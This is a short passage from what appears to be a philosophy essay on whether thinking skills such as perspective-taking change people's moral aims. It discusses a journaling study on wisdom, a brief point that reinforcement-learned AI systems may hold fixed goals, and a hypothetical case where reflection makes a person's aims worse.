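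Thinking skills are hard to separate from moral aims, as an experiment that Lees and Young discuss illustrates. In 2018 Brian Bruya and Monika Ardelt reported that students who kept a journal about the values and beliefs of wise people later scored higher on measures of wisdom than students whose journals were about character strengths. Lees and Young suggest that practice in taking another person's perspective may have contributed. But these students were also thinking about admirable aims, which could have had the same effect. Comparing them with students who kept a journal about how successful swindlers think would help distinguish the two explanations.

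The view that the skills gradually change people's ends is compatible with neutrality in definition and, at the start, with neutrality in use, but not with neutrality in effect. It is plausible for people whose goals are vague or conflicting and who already have some sympathy for others, but much less so for an agent with one clear goal and no wish to change it. Dung thinks some machines could be like this, because reinforcement learning seems to set a system's final goal by a process independent of the system's intelligence.

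Reflection can also make a person's aims worse. Suppose Victor does feel guilty about Mrs Hale. He might notice, through doubt and perspective-taking, that his guilt conflicts with his ambition, and resolve the conflict by dismissing the guilt as a relic of his upbringing. He would then be more consistent and probably better at his job.
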